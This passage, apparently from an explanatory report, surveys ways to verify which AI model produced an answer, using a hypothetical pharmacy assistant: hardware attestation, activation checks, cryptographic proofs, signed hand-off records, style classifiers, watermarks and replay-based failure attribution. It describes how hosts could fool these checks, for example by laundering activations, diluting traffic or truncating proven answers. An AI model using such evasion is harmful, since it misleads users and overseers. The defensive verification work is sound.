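Model A's provider would have to agree to attestation, and a pharmacy is unlikely to be a large enough customer to insist on it. The provider could keep its weights secret but would have to open its server software to inspection. Song also notes that this type of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium, so a provider that used those chips alongside others could attest only some of its answers.

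An outsider can't calculate the right hash for a closed model, so Cai and colleagues suggest checking that a model's name always comes with the same hash. This would help with model B, whose alias moved to new weights on 24 November. The pharmacy could save the hash from August, when its chief pharmacist approved the model, and have its software stop using model B as soon as the hash changed. *Attestable Audit* places an auditing program in a sealed machine of its own, where it can test secret weights and publish the scores alongside their hash. The pharmacy could ask for the tests to include a set of drug questions.

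### Rechecking a model's internal values

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates to produce the next token. They depend on the weights, so two models can produce the same text from very different activations. A host can save a compressed sample of the activations with each answer. An auditor with the same weights can later run the question and answer through the model and compare the recalculated activations with the sample. The comparison must allow for small differences because chips round numbers differently.

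TOPLOC records the top 128 activations from the final layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them to 258 bytes, according to *VeriLLM* (2025). A 320-token answer would need ten of these records, or 2.6 kilobytes. The records for all of model C's answers would add 2.6 megabytes a day to the pharmacy's storage.

Activations also show rounding that is often hard to detect from text. The rank-based text test described earlier missed many 4-bit copies. A paper listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a newer method, Activation-DiFR, that distinguishes 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly using two output tokens and needs 25% to 75% less data than existing methods.

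A dishonest host could let a small model write the answer, then run the finished text through model C to obtain genuine activations. Song calls this laundering. It could save money because a model processes finished text much faster than it generates text. To catch it, the auditor also has to check that model C would plausibly have generated each token. This is easier if the host recorded the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices.

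TOPLOC's auditor needs the model's weights and the whole conversation. The pharmacy could audit model C itself or hire someone to do it. Only the provider has model A's weights, so it would be auditing itself unless it gave an outsider access.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that avoids rerunning the whole model. The provider commits to all the activations by combining them into a tree of hashes, in which the top hash fixes every value below it. The auditor then asks to see the values along a few paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took the provider 5.8 milliseconds and the check took the auditor 12 milliseconds. zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the full calculation, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model. The faster method gives weaker assurance because it examines only a sample.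 When the auditor doesn't hold the weights, the provider also has to reveal those along each path, which a provider that keeps its weights private may refuse to do.

### Proving the whole calculation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It then proves that those weights, applied to the customer's question, produce the answer. Checking the proof doesn't require having the weights or trusting the chip maker.

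The pharmacy can check such a proof without repeating the calculation because most of a model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and checking a multiplication takes much less work than doing it. Suppose the provider claims X × Y = Z. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and compares X × (Y × r) with Z × r. If Z is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For grids with 5,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 125 billion small multiplications and the check about 75 million. Modern systems extend this idea so that the checker needs only a few values calculated from the grids. Producing the proof is still slow, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies it as the bottleneck.

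Proving time fell sharply in 2026. On 2 November Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that it built with outside researchers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives secret model substitution by a routing service as one reason for the work. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

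A second system, from MoonMath.ai, appeared the same month. The table combines results for both systems. MoonMath.ai's results come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), and FlashProve's come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights) | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion weights) |
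| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (44 a second) |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checked by default | One token | The whole answer |

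The two cost ratios have different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. The last two rows matter more to the pharmacy. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so the current version is suitable only for open-weight models such as C.

FlashProve could protect model A's weights, but by default its proof covers only the most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of an answer against a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve would also accept a shortened reply as a complete one. A provider could cut "You can take them together, but only if your doctor agrees" after the word "together", and the remaining text would pass. The shortened reply would fail under Sable, because Sable's proof includes the rule for when the model stops writing.

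FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to verify the protocol's security, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

Both systems also require a change to the model. Chips normally run models with rounded decimal numbers, and the results vary slightly with the hardware and the number of requests in progress. FlashProve and Sable replace this arithmetic with whole-number calculations that give the same result every time. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. If model C's hosts adopted Sable, the pharmacist would have to test and approve the whole-number version separately.

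Song's FlashProve-Next keeps the model's normal arithmetic and checks randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, allowing for rounding. If half the pieces were wrong, 20 random checks would miss the problem about once in a million times (0.5²⁰). A provider could secretly retry until a bad calculation passed, so the stricter default uses 315 checks. But a provider could still swap just under half the tokens in every answer and stay within the permitted limit, and removing "not" from an answer about ibuprofen could be enough to cause harm. Lowering the limit to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even in a less strict mode than the default, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth the size of Sable's, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

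### What proofs would cost the pharmacy

Suppose model A were as large as Maverick and each request were 1,024 tokens long, including the instructions and leaflet passage. Each day, proving all 6,000 answers with FlashProve would take one H100 about 15.5 hours and produce 113 gigabytes of proofs, but each proof would cover only one token at the default setting.

Suppose model C's hosts ran Sable on a 32-billion-weight model, with up to 4,096 tokens per request. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents per proof, or $64 a day for 1,000 daily answers. Proving each day's answers would take nearly 26 hours of GPU time, so a single GPU could not keep up.

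The pharmacy doesn't need a proof for every answer. Sable's arithmetic is exact, so the same question, seed and weights always give the same answer, and a host can save the question and seed and produce the proof later. The pharmacy could then pay 6.4 cents to check the 2 December answer after the customer complained. A host that had used another model could not prove that model C wrote that text, unless the two models happened to give identical answers.

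The same approach makes dilution risky for the host. If a host sent 10% of its requests to a cheaper model and the pharmacy demanded proofs for 30 random answers each evening, the host would go undetected on about 4% of days (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The proofs would cost $1.92 a day. The pharmacy must choose which answers to check after the host has given them, or the host could use the genuine model for those answers and the cheaper one for the rest.

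### From one model call to the customer's screen

An attestation or proof covers one model call. Suppose the pharmacy's rules reserve questions about drug interactions for model A, but the gateway sends one to model C by mistake. Model C's host can still supply a valid proof. The pharmacy's application might also remove a warning when it shortens model C's answer to fit the screen. The proof would still be valid for the original text, which the customer never saw.

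To cover these steps, each company has to sign what it received and what it passed on:

1. The application signs hashes of the customer's question and of the full request it sends, including the system prompt and leaflet passage.
2. The gateway signs hashes of the request it received and the one it forwarded, along with the router version and chosen model.
3. The host's sealed server signs hashes of the request, the weights and the answer.
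4. The gateway and then the application sign hashes of the answer they received and the text they passed on. For the application, that is the text on the customer's screen.

An auditor can then compare neighbouring records. If the gateway signed for an answer with hash 51be and the application signed for one with hash 77d0, the text changed between them. If the application received 51be and displayed 77d0, the change happened inside the application.

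*AEX* (2026) proposes signed records of this kind for requests that pass through several companies. It doesn't attempt to prove which weights ran, and is meant to be used alongside attestation and statistical tests. A signer can also lie. For example, a gateway could sign the reason "general question" when it really chose the provider that paid it a commission. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* addresses part of this problem by putting the router in a sealed area, so customers can check which routing software is running.

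### Signed answers and serial numbers

Checking a signed answer means checking that the signature matches the text, so a host can't move a signature from one answer to another.

The comparison also fails because model A's provider, which both publishes the expected hash and serves the answers, would be confirming its own product. A drug manufacturer usually has good reason to expose a counterfeit, because somebody else made it. If model A's provider had registered a cheaper model's weights as "model A" from the start, every signature and proof would be valid. The pharmacy could discover this only from the quality of the answers, or from an outside auditor who had tested the weights with that hash.

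## Identifying the model from the text alone

Suppose a man emails the pharmacy 80 words he copied from the medicines assistant in March 2026. In them, the assistant tells him to take a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to make up for a missed one. The pharmacy, the gateway and the providers have deleted their logs from that month. Querying a provider hundreds of times would show only what it serves now, so the pharmacy has to work from the 80 words.

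### Asking the model

An employee might start by asking the assistant whether it wrote the text. The router could send that question to any of the three models, and none of them has a memory of past answers, so a "yes" would be a guess based on the wording. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested how well models make this guess. It used sets of 1,000 texts, 100 from each of ten models, and asked each model whether it had written a given text and which of the ten had. It concluded that the models could not recognise their own writing.

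Models also get their own names wrong. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) questioned 16 models indirectly, for instance by hiding the question in a story or a picture, with up to three follow-ups. Across 90 or 120 conversations per model, the share in which a model gave a wrong identity as its own ranged from 0% to 82%. The rate can also change quickly between versions. Kimi's fell from 61% in K2.5 to 11% in K2.6. Krishna and Jain designed these questions to trip the models up, and they expect models to do adequately when asked directly.

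A model that gives the wrong name for itself isn't proof that a provider has swapped models. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that seven of 27 models misidentified themselves or their developers. Those seven models' word patterns differed clearly from other models', so the researchers attributed the errors to hallucination (confident invention) rather than copying.

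The answer can also depend on where somebody asks. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o which version of Claude it was. On the ChatGPT website it replied that it was ChatGPT, but through the API a supposedly identical model often gave confused answers. The website's hidden instructions probably include the model's name. A pharmacy could also instruct all three of its models to call themselves "the medicines assistant".

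### Recognising a model's style

A classifier trained on examples of each model's writing can identify the source of a text better than the models themselves can. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 replies from each of five chat models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek). They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each reply barely lowered the score, which suggests that much of the evidence was in the choice of words.

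Closely related models were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the classifier's accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. When the team compared replies from one model under two different sampling settings, accuracy stayed below 60% for every pair of settings, against 50% for guessing. So if model C's two hosts ran the same weights, style would be little help in telling which one had produced an answer.

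A classifier also goes out of date as providers release new versions. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this with texts of roughly 90 to 220 words from five model families. They trained their system, ATLAS, on the oldest of four versions in each family. It was right 99.7% of the time on unseen texts from those versions and 84.3% of the time on texts from newer versions. When the subject matter was also unfamiliar, accuracy fell to 74.3%, and Sun's method scored 65.3% on the same texts.

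ATLAS lightly adapts a separate copy of a language model for each family, then checks which copy best predicts the text. Suppose there were only two families, and the Claude copy gave the next word a probability of 0.06 while the GPT copy gave it 0.03. Claude would score 1 for that word and GPT would score 0.5. ATLAS averages these scores over the whole text. No word can score more than 1, so a single very unusual word can't determine the result.

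Even when ATLAS is correct, it identifies only the model family, and the pharmacy needs the version to trace forward. The pharmacy would need sample answers from each version of model B that was live in early 2026 to tell them apart. If the provider has since retired a version, nobody outside the company can collect new samples from it, so the pharmacy would have to rely on any it had saved.

Those samples should come from the pharmacy's own app, because a classifier partly learns the product around the model. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) tried to identify which of five commercial AI services had written a single answer about gifts, brands or companies. His classifier was right 97.8% of the time using the first 800 characters of each answer, and 95.8% of the time in a separate test using only 24 measurements, mostly of layout and punctuation. But when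 he trained the classifier without a group of answers collected with web search on and different prompts, it recognised none of the 120 Grok answers in that group. Żatuchin had no record of which Grok version wrote some of the training answers, so a version change may also have contributed.

### Edited and short texts

Customers paraphrase, trim and retype what they read. In Sun's study, accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the replies. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler classifier, about 640 training texts per model, and eight candidate models from different families.

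| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 81.4% |
| About a third of sentences paraphrased | 77.9% |
| Whole text paraphrased | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped of its opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 55.9% |
| 50 words from the middle of that stripped text | About 22% |
| Guessing | 12.5% |

The man's 80 words are nearer the bottom of this table in length, although he says he copied them exactly.

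The type of task may matter more to the pharmacy than editing does. Modarres and colleagues tested the classifier on prompts it had not trained on. It identified the right model for 95% of answers that gave arguments or advice, 85% of explanations, 39% of answers that combined supplied source material, and 36% of rewritten passages. The last two tasks leave a model less freedom to choose its words. Answering from a leaflet passage does too, so the medicines assistant's answers are probably harder to attribute than ordinary chat.

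Scientific abstracts polished by language models show a similar effect. In *Beyond Via* (2026), a classifier identified which of two models had polished an abstract with 80% to 90% accuracy, but with four candidates its accuracy was about 60%.

### When the writer is not on the list

Most of these classifiers, like the fingerprinting tool LLMmap, must choose from a fixed list of models. The pharmacy's classifier would still attribute the advice to A, B or C even if the man had copied it from another company's chatbot or typed it himself.

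Ko and colleagues showed that such an answer can look convincing. They trained a version of ATLAS on only GPT, Claude and Gemini, then gave it texts from other companies' models. It assigned 94% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts to Claude and 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. It could also answer "none of these", but it did so at most 0.4% of the time for the seven recent models in the main test. It did reject about 70% of texts from two older models, Falcon3 and Granite. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output, could explain why some models' texts resemble Claude's or GPT's, but the researchers don't claim that this happened with MiniMax or DeepSeek.

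A classifier can be set to name a model only when its confidence passes a threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more texts from models the classifier wasn't trained on, but also more from those it was. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty et al., 2026) tested this with 928 machine-written books in six languages, leaving each of five models out of training in turn. No method was best throughout. For one popular type of classifier, more training data worsened results on the left-out models in English, Italian and Chinese, perhaps because the classifier had become overconfident. The books averaged 59,000 words, so a longer text doesn't by itself solve the problem.

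### How often a verdict of "C" would be right

Suppose the pharmacy builds a classifier that correctly identifies 97% of model C's texts and wrongly assigns 1.5% of the other models' texts to C. As with the tests for substitution, the chance that a text assigned to C is really C's also depends on the share of answers C writes. The table applies the classifier to one day's 10,000 answers, first with C's actual share and then with a smaller one.

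| | C wrote 10% | C wrote 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from C | 1,000 | 100 |
| C's answers that the classifier labels "C" | 970 | 97 |
| Other answers that it labels "C" | 135 | About 149 |
| Chance that a verdict of "C" is right | 88% | 40% |

The error rates would probably be worse for a short answer based on a leaflet. If the classifier identified 60% of C's texts and wrongly attributed 8% of the other models' texts to C, its attributions to C would be right only 45% of the time, even if C wrote 10% of answers.

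C's share of all answers may also be the wrong starting point. If the router seldom sent questions about blood thinners to C, the pharmacy should use C's share of those questions instead. If C gave dangerous advice five times as often as the other models, it would have written about 36% of the dangerous answers, and a verdict from the 97% classifier would be right 97% of the time. But the pharmacy would need separate evidence that C was more dangerous, because otherwise it would be assuming part of what it was trying to prove.

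### Watermarks

A provider can make its texts easier to recognise by adding a watermark. In a simple scheme, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. The division changes constantly, so readers don't notice a pattern.

Anyone with the key can count how many tokens came from the favoured halves. An unmarked text of 200 tokens would have about 100, give or take seven. The probability of an unmarked text having 130 or more is well under one in 10,000.

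Editing quickly weakens the mark. If each division depends on the previous four tokens, a token counts as evidence only while it and those four are unchanged. Changing a quarter of the tokens at random would leave about 24% of positions intact (0.75⁵). Rijo (2026) reports a sharp drop for OpenAI's watermark in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Before editing, OpenAI can detect the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages, with a target of 1% false alarms.

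Google DeepMind (2024) says that its watermark, SynthID, works best on long and varied text, and survives cropping and mild paraphrasing but often not thorough rewriting or translation. It is less effective on factual questions, including many about doses, because the software has fewer chances to change the wording without changing the facts.

A detected watermark usually identifies a company or product family. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, explains that SynthID's detector mainly finds the mark that Google's own tools add and would not flag text from ChatGPT. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would mark their text. Bergmann (2026) writes in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* that the mark will help infer whether, or how much, somebody used Claude.

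A provider could identify model versions by giving each one its own watermark key, but its detector would then have to try every key. With 50 keys and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, an unmarked text would have about a 39% chance of matching at least one. The provider would therefore need a much stricter threshold and would miss more genuine watermarks.

The pharmacy also can't assume its answers carry a watermark. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI is adding its watermark to ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, but developers using the API have to opt in. OpenAI introduced the watermark in October, too late for the man's text from March.

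A missing watermark is weaker evidence than a detected one, as Southern points out in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (2026). Suppose model A writes 60% of the assistant's answers, its provider watermarks all of them, and the other two providers watermark none. Suppose also that the detector has OpenAI's detection rates. If it found a watermark in a 200-token answer, the chance that A wrote the answer would be 99%. If it found none, the chance would still be 23%, or 56% if the customer had changed a quarter of the words.

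### Signed content labels

A signed label records a file's origin outside the text. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Software that creates a file can attach a cryptographically signed record of the tool used and any later edits. The record includes a hash that reveals unrecorded changes.

If the pharmacy let customers download answers as labelled PDFs, it could put the model version and an answer identifier in each label. A label with only the signer's name would identify the pharmacy, which the customer already knows. Labels are also easy to lose. When the man copied his 80 words into an email, a label on the original file would not have been copied with them. A screenshot would lose the label too, and some websites remove labels when a user uploads a file.

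### Models derived from other models

Many companies adapt an open-weight model by training it further on their own data. If one of model C's hosts had done this, the man's text might resemble C's usual style without coming from the published weights. If C itself has a fault, the pharmacy may also want to know which other models were built from it.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for whether one model was derived from another. The test sends prompts to both models and checks whether their outputs are more similar than those of unrelated models usually are. Across two collections with over 600 models in total, its precision (the share of flagged models that were derived from the suspected parent) was 90% to 95%, and its recall (the share of derived models that it flagged) was 80% to 90%.

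The test requires querying the suspect model, so the pharmacy can't run it with the man's email alone. The pharmacy could use it after a classifier had pointed to C, provided the host still ran the same model. The models in the study had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open-weight models have now. Precision would also be lower if derived models were rarer among those the pharmacy tested than in the study.

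### When several models wrote parts of the text

An answer may combine the work of several agents, which are models that each handle part of a task. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (March 2026), Nian, Cao and colleagues proposed giving each agent its own watermark key so that each agent's contribution can be identified. An auditor with all the keys slides a window along the finished text, calculates which agent's mark is strongest at each point, and looks for places where the strongest mark changes.

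With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and a DeepSeek model, given only the unmarked text, assigned 19% to 32% correctly. The marks also helped software identify which agent had caused a failed task after the researchers removed the agents' names from the transcript. The software was right in 22% to 24% of cases with the marks and in at most 4% without them.

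At 85% accuracy, the method would assign about 45 tokens of a 300-token answer to the wrong agent. Nian and colleagues also assume that every agent cooperates, and warn that heavy rewriting gradually removes the marks. If model C drafted the warfarin advice and model A rewrote it, the final text might carry only A's mark even though the error came from C.

The pharmacy would also have to plan ahead, because the keys must be in use when the agents write. For closed models such as A and B, the provider would have to add the mark, because only the provider can change how the model picks tokens.

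### Matching bacteria in food outbreaks

Food investigators face a similar problem when they have bacteria from a patient but don't know which food carried them. They sequence the bacteria's genome and compare it with a reference library. In the United States, public-health laboratories in the PulseNet network compare bacteria from patients, and the FDA's GenomeTrakr network also collects sequences from food and factories. A *Listeria* genome has about three million letters. If samples from two patients differ at only five of them, both probably came from the same recent source.

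A bacterial genome match is stronger evidence of origin than a resemblance in writing style. Bacteria copy their genomes almost exactly, whereas a model can answer the same question in different words each time. An unfamiliar strain also has no close match in the genome library, but a classifier with a fixed list of models always picks one of them, even when the text came from a model not on the list.

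Even so, investigators don't blame a company on a genome match alone. One strain can survive in a factory for years and contaminate several products, or reach two factories from the same farm. So investigators also ask patients what they ate, check receipts and loyalty-card records, and follow lot codes back through the supply chain. They look for a food that fits all this evidence.

The pharmacy may still have billing records after its logs are gone. Suppose the man's copy shows that he received the advice at 14:20 on 9 March, and the gateway's bill lists the calls made in each hour. If the bill shows no calls to model C between 14:00 and 15:00, C didn't write the text, however closely the style matches. If C handled 300 of that hour's 400 calls, a verdict of "C" from the 97% classifier would be right more than 99% of the time. The bill might also show that all 300 calls went to the same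 host, which can't be determined from the text's style.

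## Working out which component caused the harm

Suppose a mother asks the medicines assistant how much infant paracetamol to give her three-year-old. The leaflet gives 7.5 ml, but the assistant tells her 15 ml. This time the logs are complete, and they show that the new version of model B wrote the answer. The pharmacy still doesn't know what made the answer wrong, because model B may have copied the wrong number from its input rather than introduced the error itself.

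*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes an error made by a team of agents. One agent ran code that correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A later agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. If a third agent had written that answer, a search for the model that produced it would have found one that only repeated what it was given.

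### Seven places to look

Several components could have turned 7.5 ml into 15 ml, and an investigator can test each one by changing it and running the request again.

| Component | How it could cause the error | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | It misreads the dosing table | Use the previous version |
| Retrieved document | The search returns the leaflet for another product | Supply the right leaflet |
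| Tool result | A dose calculator treats the child's weight in pounds as kilograms | Correct the weight |
| Product instructions | An instruction to give the maximum dose leads the model to the wrong row | Restore the previous instructions |
| Router's choice | A dosing question looks simple and goes to a weak model | Send it to model A |
| Earlier answer in the chat | Model C has already got the child's age wrong | Remove or correct that answer |
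| Serving software | A fault on one type of chip corrupts some tokens | Run the same version on other chips |

Earlier answers are particularly suspect in a product that routes between models. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that changed only the apparent source of a wrong claim. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory store than when it appeared as their own thought. Applications normally pass on earlier replies in a chat as the assistant's own, so one model may treat another's mistake as its own earlier conclusion.

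### Replaying the request

To replay a request, the investigator sends the exact text that model B originally received to the same version with the same settings 100 times, and counts how many answers give the wrong dose. The investigator then changes one component and repeats the 100 runs.

One rerun would prove very little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A version that gets the dose wrong 18% of the time will get it right in 82% of single reruns. If the pharmacy ran it ten times, all ten answers would be right about one time in seven (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14), and the pharmacy would then wrongly clear the model.

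The request has to name the dated version, since the alias may have moved again. Fallbacks and the gateway's cache must be off. With the cache on, the investigator may receive 100 copies of one stored answer. The rerun should also use the saved leaflet passage and tool results, because a fresh search might return something else. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) explains more generally that when a whole task is rerun, later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Its method therefore keeps everything before the decision fixed and edits only the model's input at that point. A pharmacist should then mark the answers without knowing which run they came from.

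Here are some invented results.

| What the investigator changed | Wrong doses in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Model B's previous version | 2 |
| The leaflet's previous layout | 4 |
| The previous product instructions | 17 |
| Earlier messages removed | 19 |
| Model A in place of model B | 1 |

The first row is a control, and Canale and Soulis (2026) show why it is needed in *ReplayRCA*. They collected 62 failed runs by agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop, and asked 13 models to repair each run by replacing a single action. To test a repair, software restored the state just before that action, substituted the new one, and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. When they instead picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, so without a control a useless repair would have seemed to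 work about that often.

### What 18 failures against 2 can support

If the two versions of model B were equally likely to fail, each of the 20 failures would be as likely to come from one as from the other, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 would happen about once in 2,500 attempts. The best estimate is that the new version raised the failure rate on this request by 16 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 8 to 24. About 16 of every 18 wrong doses from the new version would not have happened with the old one.

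That is good evidence that the version change mattered, but it doesn't show that it was the only cause, and the leaflet row in the table suggests it wasn't. To find out, the investigator runs the one remaining combination, the old version with the old layout, and gets 2 failures.

| | Old leaflet layout | New leaflet layout |
|---|---|---|
| Old version of model B | 2 | 2 |
| New version of model B | 4 | 18 |

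Neither change does much harm alone. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which also reruns steps and measures the shift in outcomes, uses Shapley values to divide credit in such cases. A Shapley value averages a component's effect over every order in which the changes could have happened. The new version adds 2 failures if it comes before the new layout and 16 if it comes after, so its share is (2 + 16)/2 = 9. The new layout adds 0 if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its share is 7, and the two shares add up to the whole rise of 16.

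These shares don't determine who was at fault. If the new leaflet is accurate and pharmacists can read it easily, most people would expect a model to read it too. The pharmacy might still go back to the old layout that afternoon, because it can do so without waiting for model B's provider.

The 18% also applies to only one question, so it doesn't mean that 540 of model B's 3,000 daily answers are wrong, and the old version may be worse on other subjects. Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. The investigator would need over 1,100 runs of each to reliably tell a 4% failure rate from a 2% one. As with the watermark keys, each extra component tested adds another chance of a false alarm.

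### Replays that agree with each other and are still wrong

A rerun in December tests the provider's servers as they are in December. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a version of this problem without a language model. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored five copies of each. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers, and once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

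Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who explains a failure by replay to report how closely an unedited replay matches the original. They warn that exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers. The pharmacy can instead compare how often the error occurs in reruns with how often it occurred originally. If 7 of the 40 customers who asked much the same question in the first days of December were told the wrong dose, then getting the wrong dose in 18% of reruns fits what happened. Never getting it would mean that something had changed since, and the investigator would have to find out what before swapping any components.

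If the provider has already retired the August version, the pharmacy can't produce the figure of 2 in 100 at all.

### Finding the faulty step in a long log

The paracetamol answer needed one model call and a leaflet search. Agents that handle refunds or write software can take 50 steps or more, and rerunning every step 100 times is expensive. Researchers are therefore building software that reads the log of a failed run to identify which agent and step caused the failure.

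The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 logs of failed runs. Experts marked the decisive error in each, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Fifty-eight of the logs come from a hand-built team of agents and average 52 steps. The other 126 come from teams assembled by software and average 9 steps.

In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the wrong result. Their software maps which steps used information from which others, and labels where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It selects up to four possible causes, then asks a language model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Guo and colleagues focus on hand-overs between agents, and check whether each receiving agent faithfully used what it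 was given.

| Method | Hand-built teams: right agent | Hand-built teams: right step | Assembled teams: right agent | Assembled teams: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| One reading of the whole log (2025) | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

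Accuracy has improved a lot since 2025, but on the longer logs both methods still identify the wrong step about two times in three. Some of the improvement comes from better models rather than better methods of tracing the error. When Guo and colleagues gave the whole log to Jev, the model behind their method, and simply asked for the decisive step, it was right 24.1% of the time on the hand-built teams and 50.0% on the others.

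This analysis is also starting to take fewer tokens. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and keeps only the steps that fed into it. In four tests, two of them on logs averaging 156 steps, the method was 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

### Why some scores are much higher

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *RecordRoute* that their software found the exact step that caused the failure in 90.9% of cases in one dataset, *Who&When Pro*, but in only 27.1% of cases in another, which contains 218 failures that happened naturally. *Who&When Pro* consists of runs that were going well until its makers deliberately inserted an error, so they know the correct answer when scoring.

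Errors inserted into agent logs can leave clues unrelated to the mistake itself. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that processed each step separately, so it could not compare a claim with anything earlier in the log. It found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors in the two agent systems that record their reasoning. In one of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time. Models fine-tuned on those logs scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error.

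A pharmacy buying such software should therefore ask how it performs on natural failures, and expect reasonable people to disagree about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores ranked lists of steps, so software gets some credit for listing steps that only some annotators blamed.

Canale and Soulis test whether the proposed repair works instead of relying on expert labels. Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models, raising the success rate by 51.3 points over the control, but the gaps between models were too small to rank them with confidence. In 87% of cases, GPT-6 Astra picked the step that most other models chose. This was the highest rate of any model, yet it came eighth at repairing the runs. A repair can also succeed at a step other than the one where the error began. In one run, rewriting an email at step 43 rescued all five continuations,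 while looking up an order at step 34 rescued three.

A simpler error in reading logs is to count a component's failures without considering how often it was used. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the test cases used that route, so the result doesn't show a particular weakness in how agents treat such responses. Likewise, model A writes 60% of the medicines assistant's answers, so finding that it wrote 60% of the wrong doses would be no evidence against it. The software is most useful for choosing which few steps to replay.

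### Tomatoes and peppers in 2008

In May 2008, the PulseNet laboratories detected an outbreak of *Salmonella* Saintpaul in several US states. *National Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections* reports that early investigations linked the illness to raw tomatoes, but new cases kept appearing. In mid-June, investigators studied customers of one Texas restaurant and two branches of a chain, comparing 77 who had fallen ill with 71 who had not.

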